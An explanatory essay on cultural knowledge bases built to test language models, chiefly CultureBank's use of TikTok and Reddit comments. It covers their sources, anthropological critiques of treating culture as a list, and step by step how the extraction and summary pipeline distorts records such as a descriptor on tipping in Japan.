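# Cultural knowledge bases built from online stories: fixed labels, changing context and language models

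## What a cultural knowledge base is, and two views of culture

A cultural knowledge base is a searchable collection of statements about the practices, norms or beliefs of named groups. Typical statements are that Norwegians save sweets for Saturdays, or that people in Chinese cities pay by phone. Researchers build these collections mainly to test or improve the cultural knowledge of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some collections draw on encyclopedias and web pages, while *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on TikTok and Reddit comments about life at home and abroad.

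Shi and colleagues illustrate their method with a comment from a traveller in Japan who left a tip as thanks, which the owner returned. Their software turns the comment into a record with labelled fields. The cultural group is Japan, the context is "in Japan", the actors are customers, the recipients are service staff, the behaviour is an attempt to tip and the goal is to express gratitude. An agreement score of 0 marks tipping as contrary to the local norm. This kind of record, which links a group and a setting to a behaviour, is called a cultural descriptor. The name in its first field is the group label. The comment is a self-narrative, a person's own account of a cultural experience.

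The descriptor supplies what the traveller most needs. With it, a model can advise against leaving cash on the table and warn that the staff may hand it back. The entry lacks most of the context, which is the set of features of a situation (place, roles, relationship, purpose, time) that change what a behaviour means or whether it is fitting. Its context field holds only the name of the country, so the same entry covers a noodle counter, a country inn and a private guide. It also doesn't distinguish a tourist from someone who has just taken a job in Osaka and is out with a new boss. The TikTok comments in CultureBank run from May 2019 to August 2023, and habits may have changed since. The story also comes from the customer and doesn't include the owner's reason for returning the money.

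A fuller record narrows some of these gaps. CultureBank's entry on tipping in Australia names restaurants and bars as the setting, gives fair wages and good service as the reasons customers need not tip, and adds that tipping occurs in some high-end establishments. Its agreement level is 0.5, which means that half the comments in a cluster of similar ones affirm the described behaviour. A reader cannot tell from this number whether the other commenters had eaten somewhere expensive, were visitors from a country where people tip, or simply disagreed.

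### Why developers wanted such collections

Critics often say that language models mirror Western perspectives because their training text does. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) give a small demonstration with GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model. A user in China chats with it about dragons and coffee. The replies are fluent, but they don't reflect that people in China think well of dragons and that espresso is hard to find there. When the researchers add statements about East Asian culture to the prompt, the replies fit the user's situation. When they use statements about European views instead, the model describes dragons as evil monsters and recommends a strong cup of coffee.

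One conversation with an old model proves little about models in general, and broader tests give more mixed results than the complaint suggests. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge cultural statements true or false, and compared countries such as the United States, China and France with poorer or less documented ones such as Laos and Bhutan. The smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 59.8 out of 100 on the first group and 33.5 on the second, while ChatGPT scored 93.6 and 92.1. However, a language model invented the false statements, which may have made them easy to spot.

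Questions written by people gave a clearer pattern. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 such questions on 45 regions, each verified by five annotators. Models did consistently worse on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East.

The other motive was to capture everyday local experience, much of which Shi and colleagues argue is missing from formal sources such as Wikipedia. One of their examples is that some South Africans resent having to work out prices and taxes separately while others do not mind. They also object that earlier collections stated a practice as a fact about a group although its members differ.

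### From StereoKG to CultureBank

Social scientists were compiling records of cultures long before language models existed. The Human Relations Area Files, a large collection of ethnographic material, is now an online database. Computer scientists started with databases of common sense, such as ConceptNet, which hold assertions that almost everyone would accept. Researchers turned to culture when they noticed how much common sense depends on who is speaking.

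In *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) searched Reddit and Twitter for sentences in fixed patterns, such as questions that begin "Why are" followed by the name of a group. They thought the boundary between cultural knowledge and stereotype was too unclear to draw, so they used the two terms interchangeably. The results seem to reflect this, as a sentiment classifier rated 49.3% of the entries about the French as negative. Three student annotators checked 100 entries for coherence, completeness and relevance. Of the entries that merged several posts, 59.2% passed, compared with 44.0% of those based on a single post, so repetition improved quality modestly.

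Nguyen and colleagues' system, CANDLE, uses a huge crawl of ordinary web pages instead of social media. Its filter keeps only generic statements, which removes a lot of noise but also every first-hand account. For example, "Germans like their currywurst" passes the filter, but a sentence about someone's trip to Germany to eat currywurst does not.

Fung and colleagues built CultureAtlas from Wikipedia articles, pages up to two links away, and versions in the main language of the culture concerned. They wanted to distinguish cultures more finely than by nation. Their opening example is the red envelope of money given at Chinese New Year. Customs in Beijing and Shanghai differ from those in Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong, so a newcomer who knew only the "Chinese" custom could easily give offence. In southern China, according to one entry, married people typically give the envelopes to unmarried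 people, most of whom are children.

CultureBank then went back to social media and used the personal stories that CANDLE's filter discards. Its software extracts descriptors from the comments, groups similar descriptors and summarises each group. Shi and colleagues present it as a complement to collections from formal sources and do not claim it is comprehensive.

| Collection | Built by | Source | Form of one record | Size |
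| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StereoKG | Deshpande and colleagues | Reddit and Twitter questions and statements | Subject, predicate, object | 4,722 entries on 5 nationalities and 5 religious groups (atheists included) |
| CANDLE | Nguyen and colleagues | C4, a crawl of web pages | Subject, facet (such as food), one sentence | 1.1 million assertions in 60,000 clusters, on 386 subjects |
| CultureAtlas | Fung and colleagues | Wikipedia and linked pages | One sentence, plus fields such as region, ethnicity, religion, age and marital status | 127,000 sentences, 21,000 of them with fields |
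| CultureBank | Shi and colleagues | TikTok and Reddit comments | Eleven fields, among them group, context, behaviour and agreement | 11,754 descriptors from TikTok, 11,236 from Reddit |

Some more recent work does not use outside text. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes how to extract cultural knowledge from language models themselves, as if-then chains that connect actions with intentions and consequences. These records are richer in form, but they can contain only what the models have already learned.

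### Culture as a list, and culture as something people do

All these projects rest on the idea that culture is shared knowledge that people can write down item by item. In the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues define culture as the knowledge that a relatively large group of people shares about its beliefs, practices and behaviours. The longer definition in the published version includes norms, values and "patterned ways of behaving" that are characteristic of a society, a race or a period of time. Under either definition, culture is a set of statements, each of which holds for a group to some degree. This view has considerable practical appeal because software can search and count such statements and a reviewer can check them one at a time.

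AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, call this framing "culture-as-knowledge". They hand-picked 20 cultural tests for language models and concluded that most of the prominent ones treat culture as either facts to recall or attitudes that a survey can measure. Anthropologists gave up on that approach some time ago. Franz Boas was already arguing in the early twentieth century against describing a culture as a list of traits, without its history and setting.

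In the rival view, people enact culture when they deal with one another. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz spoke of "webs of significance" that people weave, and asked for "thick description", an account of what an act means to the people involved. A thin description of the returned tip would record only that money crossed a counter twice, without explaining whether the owner was correcting a foreigner's mistake, declining a favour or guarding the shop's reputation. The sociologist Erving Goffman treated everyday life as a performance in which people take on roles and hold each other to them. Hall and Bucholtz (2013), in *Epilogue*, give the example of the television judge Simon Cowell, who could call a contestant's singing "pathetic" because audiences expected it of a cruel but honest judge. The same words would cause trouble in most other settings.

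Bucholtz and Hall had earlier drawn this tradition together in *Identity and interaction* (2005) as five principles about identity, which they define as the social positioning of self and other. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) applies the principles to culture more widely.

- Emergence: people produce identity in the course of interaction and do not simply bring it with them. When a Latina high-school student challenges a rival in Spanish, and the rival retorts that her Spanish is not much good, the two are contesting on the spot who counts as properly Mexican.
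- Positionality: identity has several levels at once, from nationality down to a role within a single conversation. A linguist who interviews a Shetland woman about the Scots language is the expert until they reach her local dialect, where the expert is the woman.
- Indexicality: forms of speech point to social meanings. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink suggests a speaker from the American Midwest, while among the Malagasy of Madagascar a polite, skilfully indirect style suggests a man.
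- Relationality: an identity gets its meaning from its relation to others. An American researcher who was interviewing a Vietnamese immigrant about a local English-only movement set herself apart from the Americans who supported it, and the woman began to answer more directly.
- Partialness: every account of a culture is incomplete and depends on who gives it. The traveller who wrote about the returned tip knew one side of the counter.

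The view of culture that someone building a collection takes affects what they count as data. If culture is knowledge, a comment is useful for the fact it contains, but if culture is something people enact, then who wrote the comment, for whom, and how others replied also matter. Most of that context is lost when software condenses a few dozen comments into one line.

### Where a fixed record goes wrong

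A record can lack the context that gives an act its meaning. Zhou and colleagues cite Elaine Chun's study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" style of English. A girl talking to her immigrant parents may use it to accommodate them, but between two classmates it can be mockery. A descriptor that only linked the style to the group would not help anyone tell these uses apart.

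Cultural descriptions can also become outdated. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That image originally referred to the working-class, immigrant history of an industrial city, but many residents now work in health care or higher education. Much of what the image described is gone, and newer comments would not necessarily show this, because people keep repeating the image.

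A record that is right about a group can also be wrong about the person who is asking. CultureBank contains a descriptor that Italian Americans identify as Italian American with varying levels of connection to Italian heritage. Its agreement level is 1.0, meaning that all the comments behind it affirm the statement, but it gives a model no basis for guessing whether a particular Italian American user speaks Italian or has ever wanted to. More detailed context fields would help with the accent, and regular updates would help with some outdated customs, but to be right about an individual user, a model has to learn something about that user.

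These faults do not force a choice between the two views. Some cultural facts are stable and easy to list. CultureBank's Rwandan descriptor, which gives Kinyarwanda as the primary language alongside Swahili and English, is unlikely to mislead many people. Zhou and colleagues, who lean toward the second view, name two tasks that may not require general cultural competence: showing the local currency in generated images, and keeping a shopping program from buying food that breaks religious dietary laws. A list is enough for the currency and mostly enough for the food, although someone still has to ask whether the shopper follows those laws. CultureBank also allows for variation through its context fields, its agreement levels and the range of years released with each descriptor.

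Researchers in the field are aware of much of this. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 40% reported covering too few cultures, 28% reported categories too coarse to capture variation within groups, and 12% reported data that did not change as culture does. These figures overlap because a paper could report several limitations. Nationality stood in for culture in 36% of the papers, and 14% raised the concern that stereotypes were being collected as if they were knowledge. Zhou and colleagues extend this concern into a general argument about data mined from talk about groups.

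The survey counts the faults that papers admit to, which is a poor measure of how common each fault is. Only about seven of the 57 papers mention the lack of change over time, but that doesn't mean the other fifty had solved it. Zhou and colleagues judge that cultural test sets are largely static. The order of the complaints is still informative, because the most frequent one, coverage, is the one that researchers can reduce by collecting more of the same kind of data. A collection with ten times as many groups would still need a way to handle disagreement within a group and customs that people have dropped.

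## Choosing the stories: who is speaking about whom

The search terms used to find online stories decide much of what a collection will contain. For the TikTok part of CultureBank, Shi and colleagues used the platform's research interface to gather posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They collected 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments from May 2019 to August 2023. Reddit users seldom use hashtags, so the team also searched posts and comments there for cultural keywords, which returned 7 million comments. A classifier labelled 2.6 million of these as relevant to culture, and the team processed a random sample of 528,000 to limit the computation needed.

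### Who writes about culture shock

People who use the phrase "culture shock" have usually noticed something that differs from home. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people often post only when something surprises or shocks them, so their data may exaggerate striking differences and underrepresent mundane or widely shared habits. They also favor differences by instructing their extraction software to keep traits that set a group apart and skip practices common to many cultures. One entry describes Icelandic parents who leave babies outside to nap in the cold. Someone moving to Reykjavik also needs to know how people there rent a flat or call in sick, but those habits are less likely to shock anyone.

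CultureBank uses only English text because the open models it relied on handled other languages poorly. An English comment about life in Iceland or Japan may come from a visitor, a migrant or a local addressing foreigners. Locals mostly discuss their customs with each other in their own language, so CultureBank has none of those conversations.

Some of the commenters are insiders. Team members who labelled examples to train the TikTok classifier were told to keep even slightly relevant remarks such as "we also do the same". The five Reddit forums with the most relevant comments were AskAnAmerican, france, explainlikeimfive, AskEurope and thenetherlands. In two of these, people answer questions about their own countries. But foreigners often ask the questions, so what outsiders find odd still influences what insiders talk about. TikTok comments similarly depend on whoever made the video. The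 search produced about 21 comments per post, so many of the accounts are reactions to the same person's claim, not independent reports.

None of CultureBank's eleven fields records whose perspective a descriptor gives. The "actor" field names the person who performs the behaviour, who may not be the person telling the story. For example, the preprint by Shi and colleagues includes a fuller version of the tipping entry from Japan, which reads that in Japan "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff", but that Japanese culture considers this rude or unnecessary. The custom of trying to tip evidently belongs to foreign visitors, yet the entry presents it as something people do in Japan.

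Similar stories can also be filed under the visitor's group. An entry with the group label "American" and the context "in France" reports that people experience culture shock over things like electricity bills and driving habits. A model that looked up French customs by group label would miss this entry. Shi and colleagues recommend that future projects track "through whose lens" a behaviour is seen. To find this out for an entry in CultureBank, a reviewer would have to go back to the comments.

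### How the platform changes the picture

The team used the same 36 topics for both platforms, so they can be compared. The table gives the share of descriptors in the six topics with the widest gaps in percentage points.

| Topic | TikTok | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural exchange | 6.6% | 19.8% |
| Community and identity | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Cultural and environmental appreciation | 3.9% | 9.2% |
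| Social norms and etiquette | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Food and dining | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Consumer behaviour | 5.0% | 1.1% |

The Reddit descriptors suggest that people's main cultural concerns are belonging and contact between groups, while the TikTok descriptors suggest manners and meals. The platforms probably do attract different people and different kinds of talk, but part of the difference may come from the method. The team searched TikTok by hashtag and Reddit largely by keyword, and used a different classifier and a different extraction model for each. The Reddit comments also go back to 2005.

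Both halves cover the world unevenly. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether retrieved text makes models more culturally aware, found that about 25% of CultureBank's entries concern the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. English-only data and the large amount of data from AskAnAmerican would both raise that figure. But the same study found that the American share of the Wikipedia-based CultureAtlas was about 19%, so replacing social media with an encyclopedia would apparently reduce the skew only a little.

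### The argument that talk about culture yields only stereotypes

A larger and better balanced sample would fix some of these problems, but it would not answer an objection from Zhou and colleagues. They argue that anyone who mines facts about groups from talk about those groups can only learn stereotypes. Their argument builds on indexicality, Bucholtz and Hall's principle that forms of speech point to social meanings.

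1. Collections like CultureBank consist of statements that a certain belief or practice is widely accepted in a certain group. Each statement links a behaviour to a group, so that the behaviour can serve as a sign, or index, of membership.
2. A link of this kind can exist before anyone notices it. Take the Midwestern "pop", which other Americans call "soda". A linguist with enough recordings could establish the pattern even if no Midwesterner had ever thought about it. The bare correlation is a first-order index.
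3. Once people notice the correlation, they form beliefs about it. Americans who know that Midwesterners say "pop" can joke about the word, or use it to sound Midwestern. The shared belief is a higher-order index, and it is a piece of American culture in its own right.
4. A comment about what Midwesterners say is direct evidence of the belief. It is only indirect evidence of what anyone in Ohio says when ordering a drink.
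5. The sociolinguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a linguistic form that people openly discuss. Software that collects such discussion therefore collects stereotypes.

The conclusion sounds harsher than it is because the last step relies on a technical definition of "stereotype". A stereotype in Labov's sense can be accurate and harmless, as the belief about "pop" is. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Zhou and colleagues write more cautiously that this kind of work is "primarily" about stereotypes and "only incidentally" about the cultures under discussion. Even this version of the argument has serious consequences, because it means that a collection made from comments about culture shock describes how the commenters see the world and leaves out any practice that nobody talks about.

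Repetition does not show whether a stereotype is accurate. If twenty commenters agree that Germans are punctual, the idea is in circulation, but they may all have picked it up from each other. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) discusses a recent example, online claims that an AI wrote a particular text. Such claims help to fix a shared idea of what AI writing looks like, and their social effects depend little on their accuracy. Some widespread beliefs do match behaviour, however. According to *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, beliefs about the characters of Canadians and Americans correspond to how people in the two countries write on Twitter.

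Zhou and colleagues worry most about an image that persists after its basis has gone, like that of the unpretentious, sports-loving Pittsburgher. The city's dialect shows how this happens. According to the sociolinguist Barbara Johnstone's *Dialect and identity* (2013), the children of immigrant steelworkers learned to say "slippy" for slippery and "yinz" for "you guys", and for several generations hardly anyone noticed, because everyone they met spoke the same way. During the Second World War, Pittsburghers went to places where people commented on their speech. By the 1960s local newspapers were printing lists of the words that outsiders noticed, and in 1982 a humorous dictionary became a bestseller in the city. After the steel industry collapsed in the 1980s, many young people left, and former residents went online to swap words they remembered and tell stories about strangers who had recognised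 their accent. Fewer young Pittsburghers now speak this way in daily life, but short performances of the dialect have become more common.

A program that collected comments about Pittsburgh speech would thus have found more and more material as the dialect declined. An analysis on PBS's *from sea to shining sea* site explains that people who left the city, because they had moved, favoured features that stirred nostalgia or contrasted easily with the speech of their new homes. Migrants who post under "#cultureshock" are in a similar position, although they usually describe the place they have moved to.

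### When people describe their own habits

The argument applies to talk about groups, and many self-narratives are not quite that. If a Norwegian mother truthfully writes that her children get sweets only on Saturdays, her comment is direct evidence of what happens in one household, and it would be hard to call it a stereotype. So "can only learn stereotypes" is too strong as a general claim about online stories.

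First-person reports also have limits, because people can report only what they notice about themselves. Johnstone's interviews show how little that may be. She and her colleagues interviewed more than 100 Pittsburghers, and */aw/ Goes Dahntahn* (Johnstone, 2007) compares how some of them spoke with what they believed about local speech. It tracks the vowel that makes "downtown" sound like "dahntahn".

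Esther R., born in 1917, used the local Pittsburgh vowel every time in her interview. She could not tell the two pronunciations of "I bought a house" apart when she heard them, and she did not think that Pittsburghers had an accent. Jason E., born in 1987, said that he did not speak the dialect, but he could give a dictionary-style definition of it and perform it on request. His first four attempts at the vowel were slightly off, and he corrected it only after Johnstone had said it properly. If both had posted online, a cultural knowledge base's entry on the Pittsburgh accent would have been based on Jason's posts, with nothing from Esther's.

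Vowels are a hard case because few people listen to their own. But Esther knew that she said "redd up" for tidying, and most people can say whether they tip or how they pay for groceries. First-person stories are most trustworthy about deliberate, concrete acts like these. They are least trustworthy about tone of voice, politeness and how close people stand to each other, which newcomers badly need to get right.

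Another difficulty is what people choose to tell. The Norwegian mother may mention Saturday sweets because a foreigner once found them strange. Insiders may also describe their culture through its emblems. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked people in various countries which artifacts or practices mattered most in their cultures. Brazilians named the bean stew feijoada, Germans the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral, and Nigerians pottery, festivals and languages such as Igbo. The question invites such answers, and people's everyday stories may be less emblematic. Still, the survey suggests that an insider's account may lack everyday detail.

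Finally, CultureBank's software generalizes from one person to a group when it attaches a group label, even if the writer only said "I". The risk depends on how much people within the group differ, and for personality it would be very high. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* draws on questionnaire data from 62 countries and puts the typical difference between two cultures at about a third of the difference between individuals within one. Many customs are surely more uniform than personality, especially where law or coordination requires it. CultureBank's records don't separate first-person reports from remarks about other people, so a user cannot tell which entries the stereotype argument applies to.

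### What online stories offer that formal sources lack

Zhou and colleagues say they are not dismissing the usefulness of these datasets. Higher-order indices get their meaning from lower-order ones, so a widely shared belief is often a reasonable guide to a practice, provided that the practice hasn't faded. Their criticism extends beyond social media to the collections that Fung and colleagues built from Wikipedia and Nguyen and colleagues built from web pages, because the people who wrote those texts also wrote about what they thought worth mentioning.

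Online stories are better than such sources at capturing small practical details and new habits. CultureBank records that Americans use "chickpeas" and "garbanzo beans" interchangeably, and that French electricity bills surprise newly arrived Americans. An encyclopedia article on French culture is unlikely to cover the bills, but they matter to someone who has just rented a flat in Lyon. People also comment on a new habit as soon as it annoys or impresses them. CultureBank's entry on mobile payment in Chinese cities, for example, already mentions paying by facial recognition.

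Online stories also cover groups that formal sources tend to overlook. The TikTok descriptors have 730 different group labels and the Reddit descriptors have 1,850. Shi and colleagues let the software record whatever group a comment mentioned, so the labels are not limited to nations and include Californians, Asian Americans and "people from cold weather". International students are another such group, and sorting people only by country would miss the habits and problems they share.

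However, coverage is shallower than the number of labels suggests. Each label has an average of 16 descriptors for TikTok and 6 for Reddit, and since the United States accounts for such a large share, many other groups must have fewer. Some entries are also thin. One on Alabamians lists outdoor activities, riding in the back of a truck and visiting "In and Out", presumably the Californian burger chain, as things people enjoy, with an agreement level of 1.0. For a small group, a few entries like this may be all a model has to use, and a reader from elsewhere would have trouble telling which ones are odd.

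### Checks to run on a source

Most of these problems are visible in the raw comments, so they are easiest to find before any software condenses the text. The following checks take a few days of reading and some simple counts.

- Read a few hundred comments and note who is speaking: a member of the group, a migrant, a visitor, or someone passing on what they have heard. "Cannot tell" should be one of the options. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing chatbot answers, lists cues that also help with comments. Insiders often write "I", "we" and "us" and draw on personal experience, while outsiders write "they" and observe. The cues need some judgement, because the traveller who left a tip in Japan also wrote "I" and described a personal experience.
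- In the same sample, mark the sentences that generalise. The framework's signs include a group name, a grammatical form such as the bare plural ("Germans like..."), and the attribution of lasting traits to the whole group. It counts any one of these as enough, which would catch "I'm Norwegian and my kids wait for Saturday", so a builder should require at least two. The remaining first-person accounts can then have their own category.
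- Search again without words like "culture shock". A sample of ordinary posts about cooking, work or school from the same country will show which habits people mention when they aren't explaining themselves to foreigners. For at least a few groups, this second search should be in the local language.
- Count entries by group label, topic and platform before merging anything, and keep the platform as a field in every record, as Shi and colleagues advise. If one country supplies a quarter of the entries, the builder can limit its share or look for more material on the others.
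- Compare a few dozen claims with evidence of what people do, such as sales figures, time-use surveys or recordings like Johnstone's. A web search is not enough for this. CultureBank's reviewers accepted a descriptor as "traceable" if they found sufficient related information online, and any popular image of Pittsburgh would pass that test.
- Ask members of the group what is missing. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, propose a method in which users and researchers jointly steer the collection towards knowledge that matters to the group and that language models lack. Two of the paper's authors also worked on CultureBank. Such a method can reach customs that nobody has posted about, although it depends on which members the researchers manage to recruit.

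## From comment to stored descriptor

Software turns the 720,000 comments into records because there are too many for people to read. People still shaped the result by writing the prompts, labelling the training examples and setting the cut-offs. The traveller's comment about the returned tip in Japan is a useful example because Shi and colleagues use it in their own diagram, and their finished descriptor on tipping in Japan is misleading in an instructive way.

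### The eleven fields

Earlier collections such as CANDLE store each piece of knowledge as a sentence. Shi and colleagues wanted separate fields as well, because comments are noisy and free text is hard to search and filter. They based the fields on existing lists of social factors and social norms. The last column gives the field values from their diagram for the returned tip.

| Field | What it holds | The returned tip |
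| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural group | People with a similar cultural background | Japan |
| Context | The setting of the behaviour | In Japan |
| Goal | What the behaviour is meant to achieve | Express gratitude |
| Actor | Who does it | Customers |
| Recipient | Who is on the receiving end | Service staff |
| Relation | How actor and recipient are related | – |
| Actor's behaviour | What the actor does | Attempt to tip |
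| Recipient's behaviour | What the recipient does | – |
| Other description | Anything that fits nowhere else | – |
| Topic | A subject heading | Social norms and etiquette |
| Agreement | 0 or 1 for one comment, an average for a finished descriptor | 0 |

The diagram shows no value for three fields. One is the recipient's behaviour, where the owner's refusal belongs. Without it, the only sign that the tip was unwelcome is the 0 in the last row.

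Every field except agreement accepts any text, so the same group or topic could appear under several names. Shi and colleagues used software to group similar names and keep the most common one, and they give "Aboriginal Australians" and "Indigenous Australians" as an example of two labels that need merging. People may care a good deal about which name others use for them, and frequency in English-language records is a crude way to choose it. Automatic grouping worked badly for topics, so a language model proposed 100 recurring themes, which the researchers merged, cut and reworded by hand into 36.

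### Choices made by hand

The table lists the main steps in order. The middle column shows the decisions people made, and the last column shows the checks that Shi and colleagues ran on the output.

| Step | Decided by people | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance filter | Labels on 280 training comments | 79% accuracy on 100 comments |
| Extraction of fields | Field definitions, worked examples, a definition of "cultural" | 82% accuracy across fields on 240 examples |
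| Conversion of negatives (optional) | Rules for rewriting sentences | – |
| Clustering | Minimum of five statements; settings tuned to one student's groupings | 93% match with that student; silhouette score 0.14 |
| Summary | Rules on what to include | Fidelity 89.7%, coherence 96.6% |
| Agreement level | Scoring each comment 0 or 1 | – |
| Moderation | Toxicity cut-off, keyword list, 800 labels, final review | 77% accuracy on 117 examples (classifier only) |

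The relevance filter is a small language model that sorts comments into cultural and non-cultural. It cut the TikTok comments from 720,000 to 400,000. On the 100 test comments, 69% of those it marked as cultural were cultural, and it found 78% of the cultural comments. The non-cultural comments it lets through do limited harm because the next step includes a second check. Missing cultural comments is more serious because no later step can recover them. If the filter tends to miss plain remarks that don't mention a country or the word "culture", it strengthens the hashtags' existing bias toward striking differences.

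Shi and colleagues used Llama-2-70B, a large open model from Meta, for extraction. They gave it each comment with the video's description, definitions of the fields and a few worked examples. The prompt defined "cultural information" as something that is characteristic of an identified group and reveals a side of its life "not typically seen in other cultures". It excluded generic statements and widespread practices, and repeated this rule just before the comment.

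Whether a practice is distinctive depends on what one compares it with. Leaving no tip in a restaurant seems remarkable to an American in Tokyo, but it is also normal in South Korea and much of China. If the model had applied the rule strictly, it would have discarded the traveller's comment. The model kept it, presumably because the comment presents the episode as a surprise. The rule therefore favours customs that are unusual to whoever is writing in English.

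An accuracy of 82% across fields means that about two fields in eleven were wrong on average, if the annotators scored every field. Three researchers judged 80 examples each. On a further 80 examples their kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging removes some of the errors in the fields. If the model gives the wrong goal for one comment in twenty, that goal probably won't appear in the summary. But merging doesn't remove errors that recur in the same direction, and confusion about who performs a behaviour, or about what a 0 means, is likely to recur.

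### Grouping statements that mean the same thing

Statements that mean the same thing, such as "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips", should end up in one record. The software converts each statement into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. It then puts each statement in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the nearest clusters.

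This method compares too many pairs to be practical with hundreds of thousands of statements. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) describes the same problem in another collection, whose builders first grouped similar concepts and similar cultures, then clustered statements only within those groups. Shi and colleagues also worked in two rounds, clustering the group labels first and then the statements within each group.

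The first round saves computing time, but it also determines which comments can be grouped together. If the extractor files one story about a refused tip under "Japan" and another under "American", the two statements go into different groups and never count toward the same descriptor. So a visitor's experience and a local's comment on it can end up in separate records, even though each would help to interpret the other.

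Shi and colleagues discarded clusters with fewer than five statements because a practice mentioned only once or twice may be a personal quirk. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes anything that only three or four people mentioned, which may be most of the available material on a small community.

They report two measures of cluster quality that seem to conflict. The silhouette score compares how close a statement is to its own cluster with how close it is to the next one. For one statement, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the statements in the nearest other cluster. The score is

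(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and a value near 0 means that the statement lies on the border between two. CultureBank's average is 0.14. For a statement with that score, the distance to its own cluster is 86% of the distance to the neighbouring one. A common rule of thumb calls anything above 0.25 weak and above 0.5 reasonable, so 0.14 is low, although high scores are hard to reach with embeddings that have hundreds of dimensions.

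The other measure, a 93% match with clusters that a student researcher made by hand, is more encouraging, but Shi and colleagues used the same hand-labelled set to choose the settings, so some of the match comes from tuning. The two results are compatible because people can often tell which comments belong together even when the borders between clusters are fuzzy, and most comments are not near a border that matters. The border does matter for closely related topics such as tipping in restaurants and tipping private guides.

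### Where disagreement gets lost

Embeddings capture what a sentence is about better than whether it affirms or denies something, but they don't consistently group opposite claims together or keep them apart. Shi and colleagues warn that "Japanese do not tip" and "Japanese tip" may land in different clusters. Suppose that twenty people comment on tipping in Japan. Sixteen say that people don't tip, and four say that they have tipped private guides without any trouble. If the clustering separates them, the sixteen form a cluster in which everyone agrees, and the four are dropped because they fall below the minimum cluster size of five. The resulting descriptor has an agreement level of 1.0, although a fifth of the commenters reported tipping without trouble.

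The optional negation step is meant to prevent this. Before clustering, it rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips their score, so "Japanese do not give tips, agreement 1" becomes "Japanese give tips, agreement 0". All twenty statements can then share a cluster with an agreement level of 4/20, or 0.2. A reader who knows the convention can see that most commenters deny the practice and a few affirm it.

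The next step discards most of this detail. A version of the open model Mixtral, trained on 1,000 summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4, condenses each cluster into one record. Shi and colleagues trained it because the standard model often failed to summarize mixed opinions comprehensively. Yet their prompt limits each field to a phrase or short sentence and, where opinions conflict, to the "dominating opinion". In the example, the record's text omits the private guides. Only the 0.2 reflects the four dissenters, and it doesn't show what they disagreed about.

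A summary that follows this rule can still score well on fidelity, because a minority view is seldom the main idea. Shi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a summary represents the main ideas, facts and figures of the original. The rule could easily have been to put the most common view in the behaviour field and the main exception in the field for other descriptions. The format allows this, since the Australian record does something similar by mentioning tipping in high-end establishments.

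### How tipping became "customary" in Japan

The finished descriptor on Japan presents trying to tip as customary there and also mentions that staff may return the money. Shi and colleagues print it as an example of how they generate test questions. They don't comment on its wording, but the steps described so far suggest how it came about.

The negation step is a likely cause. If most commenters wrote that people in Japan don't tip, the conversion would have turned their statements into "people in Japan tip" with a score of 0. The summary has no agreement field, so the summarising model would have described tipping as the group's behaviour, and only the score would have shown that most commenters said the opposite.

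The step is optional, however, and the sample command in Shi and colleagues' code guide runs every component except this one. The guide also describes the component as converting positive sentences to negative ones, the reverse of what the paper describes. The Australian descriptor still reads "tipping is not common or expected", so either the step did not run, its rules missed those sentences, or the summary made them negative again.

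The extractor could also have produced the same result without any conversion. In the diagram, it turns the traveller's story directly into "attempt to tip" with a score of 0. A few more such stories would form a cluster about customers who try to tip and staff who refuse. The word "attempt" and the detail about staff returning the money are more likely to have come from stories like these than from general statements that Japanese people don't tip, though both kinds of comment may well have been involved.

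In either case, the record keeps the behaviour in one field and the fact that it is unwelcome in another. The final step makes this worse. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the fields as readable paragraphs and express the score in words. Their instructions suggest phrases for a low score, including "is considered an unusual behavior" and "is highly controversial among the sampled population", and the Japanese descriptor contains both almost word for word. A low score may mean that nearly all the commenters agreed that one should not tip, but the descriptor presents this as a controversy.

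Elsewhere in the same paper, a diagram of the question-writing process gives a much better version, in which tipping in Japanese restaurants is uncommon and often declined. A reader could act on that sentence without knowing how the score works. A builder can get the same result by storing the behaviour in the form most commenters used and never using a score to reverse the meaning of a text field. Having a person read every descriptor with an agreement level below 0.5 would also help, since in those the score contradicts the text.

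### What the agreement level adds

Despite these problems, the agreement level improves on collections that store bare assertions. Nguyen and colleagues also cluster similar statements, and they give each cluster an "interestingness" score that combines features such as how frequent, specific and distinctive its statements are. A claim that many web pages repeat can score well even if many other pages dispute it, because the score does not count denials. Shi and colleagues compared their fields with those of four other cultural collections, including CANDLE and CultureAtlas, and found no equivalent of agreement in any of them.

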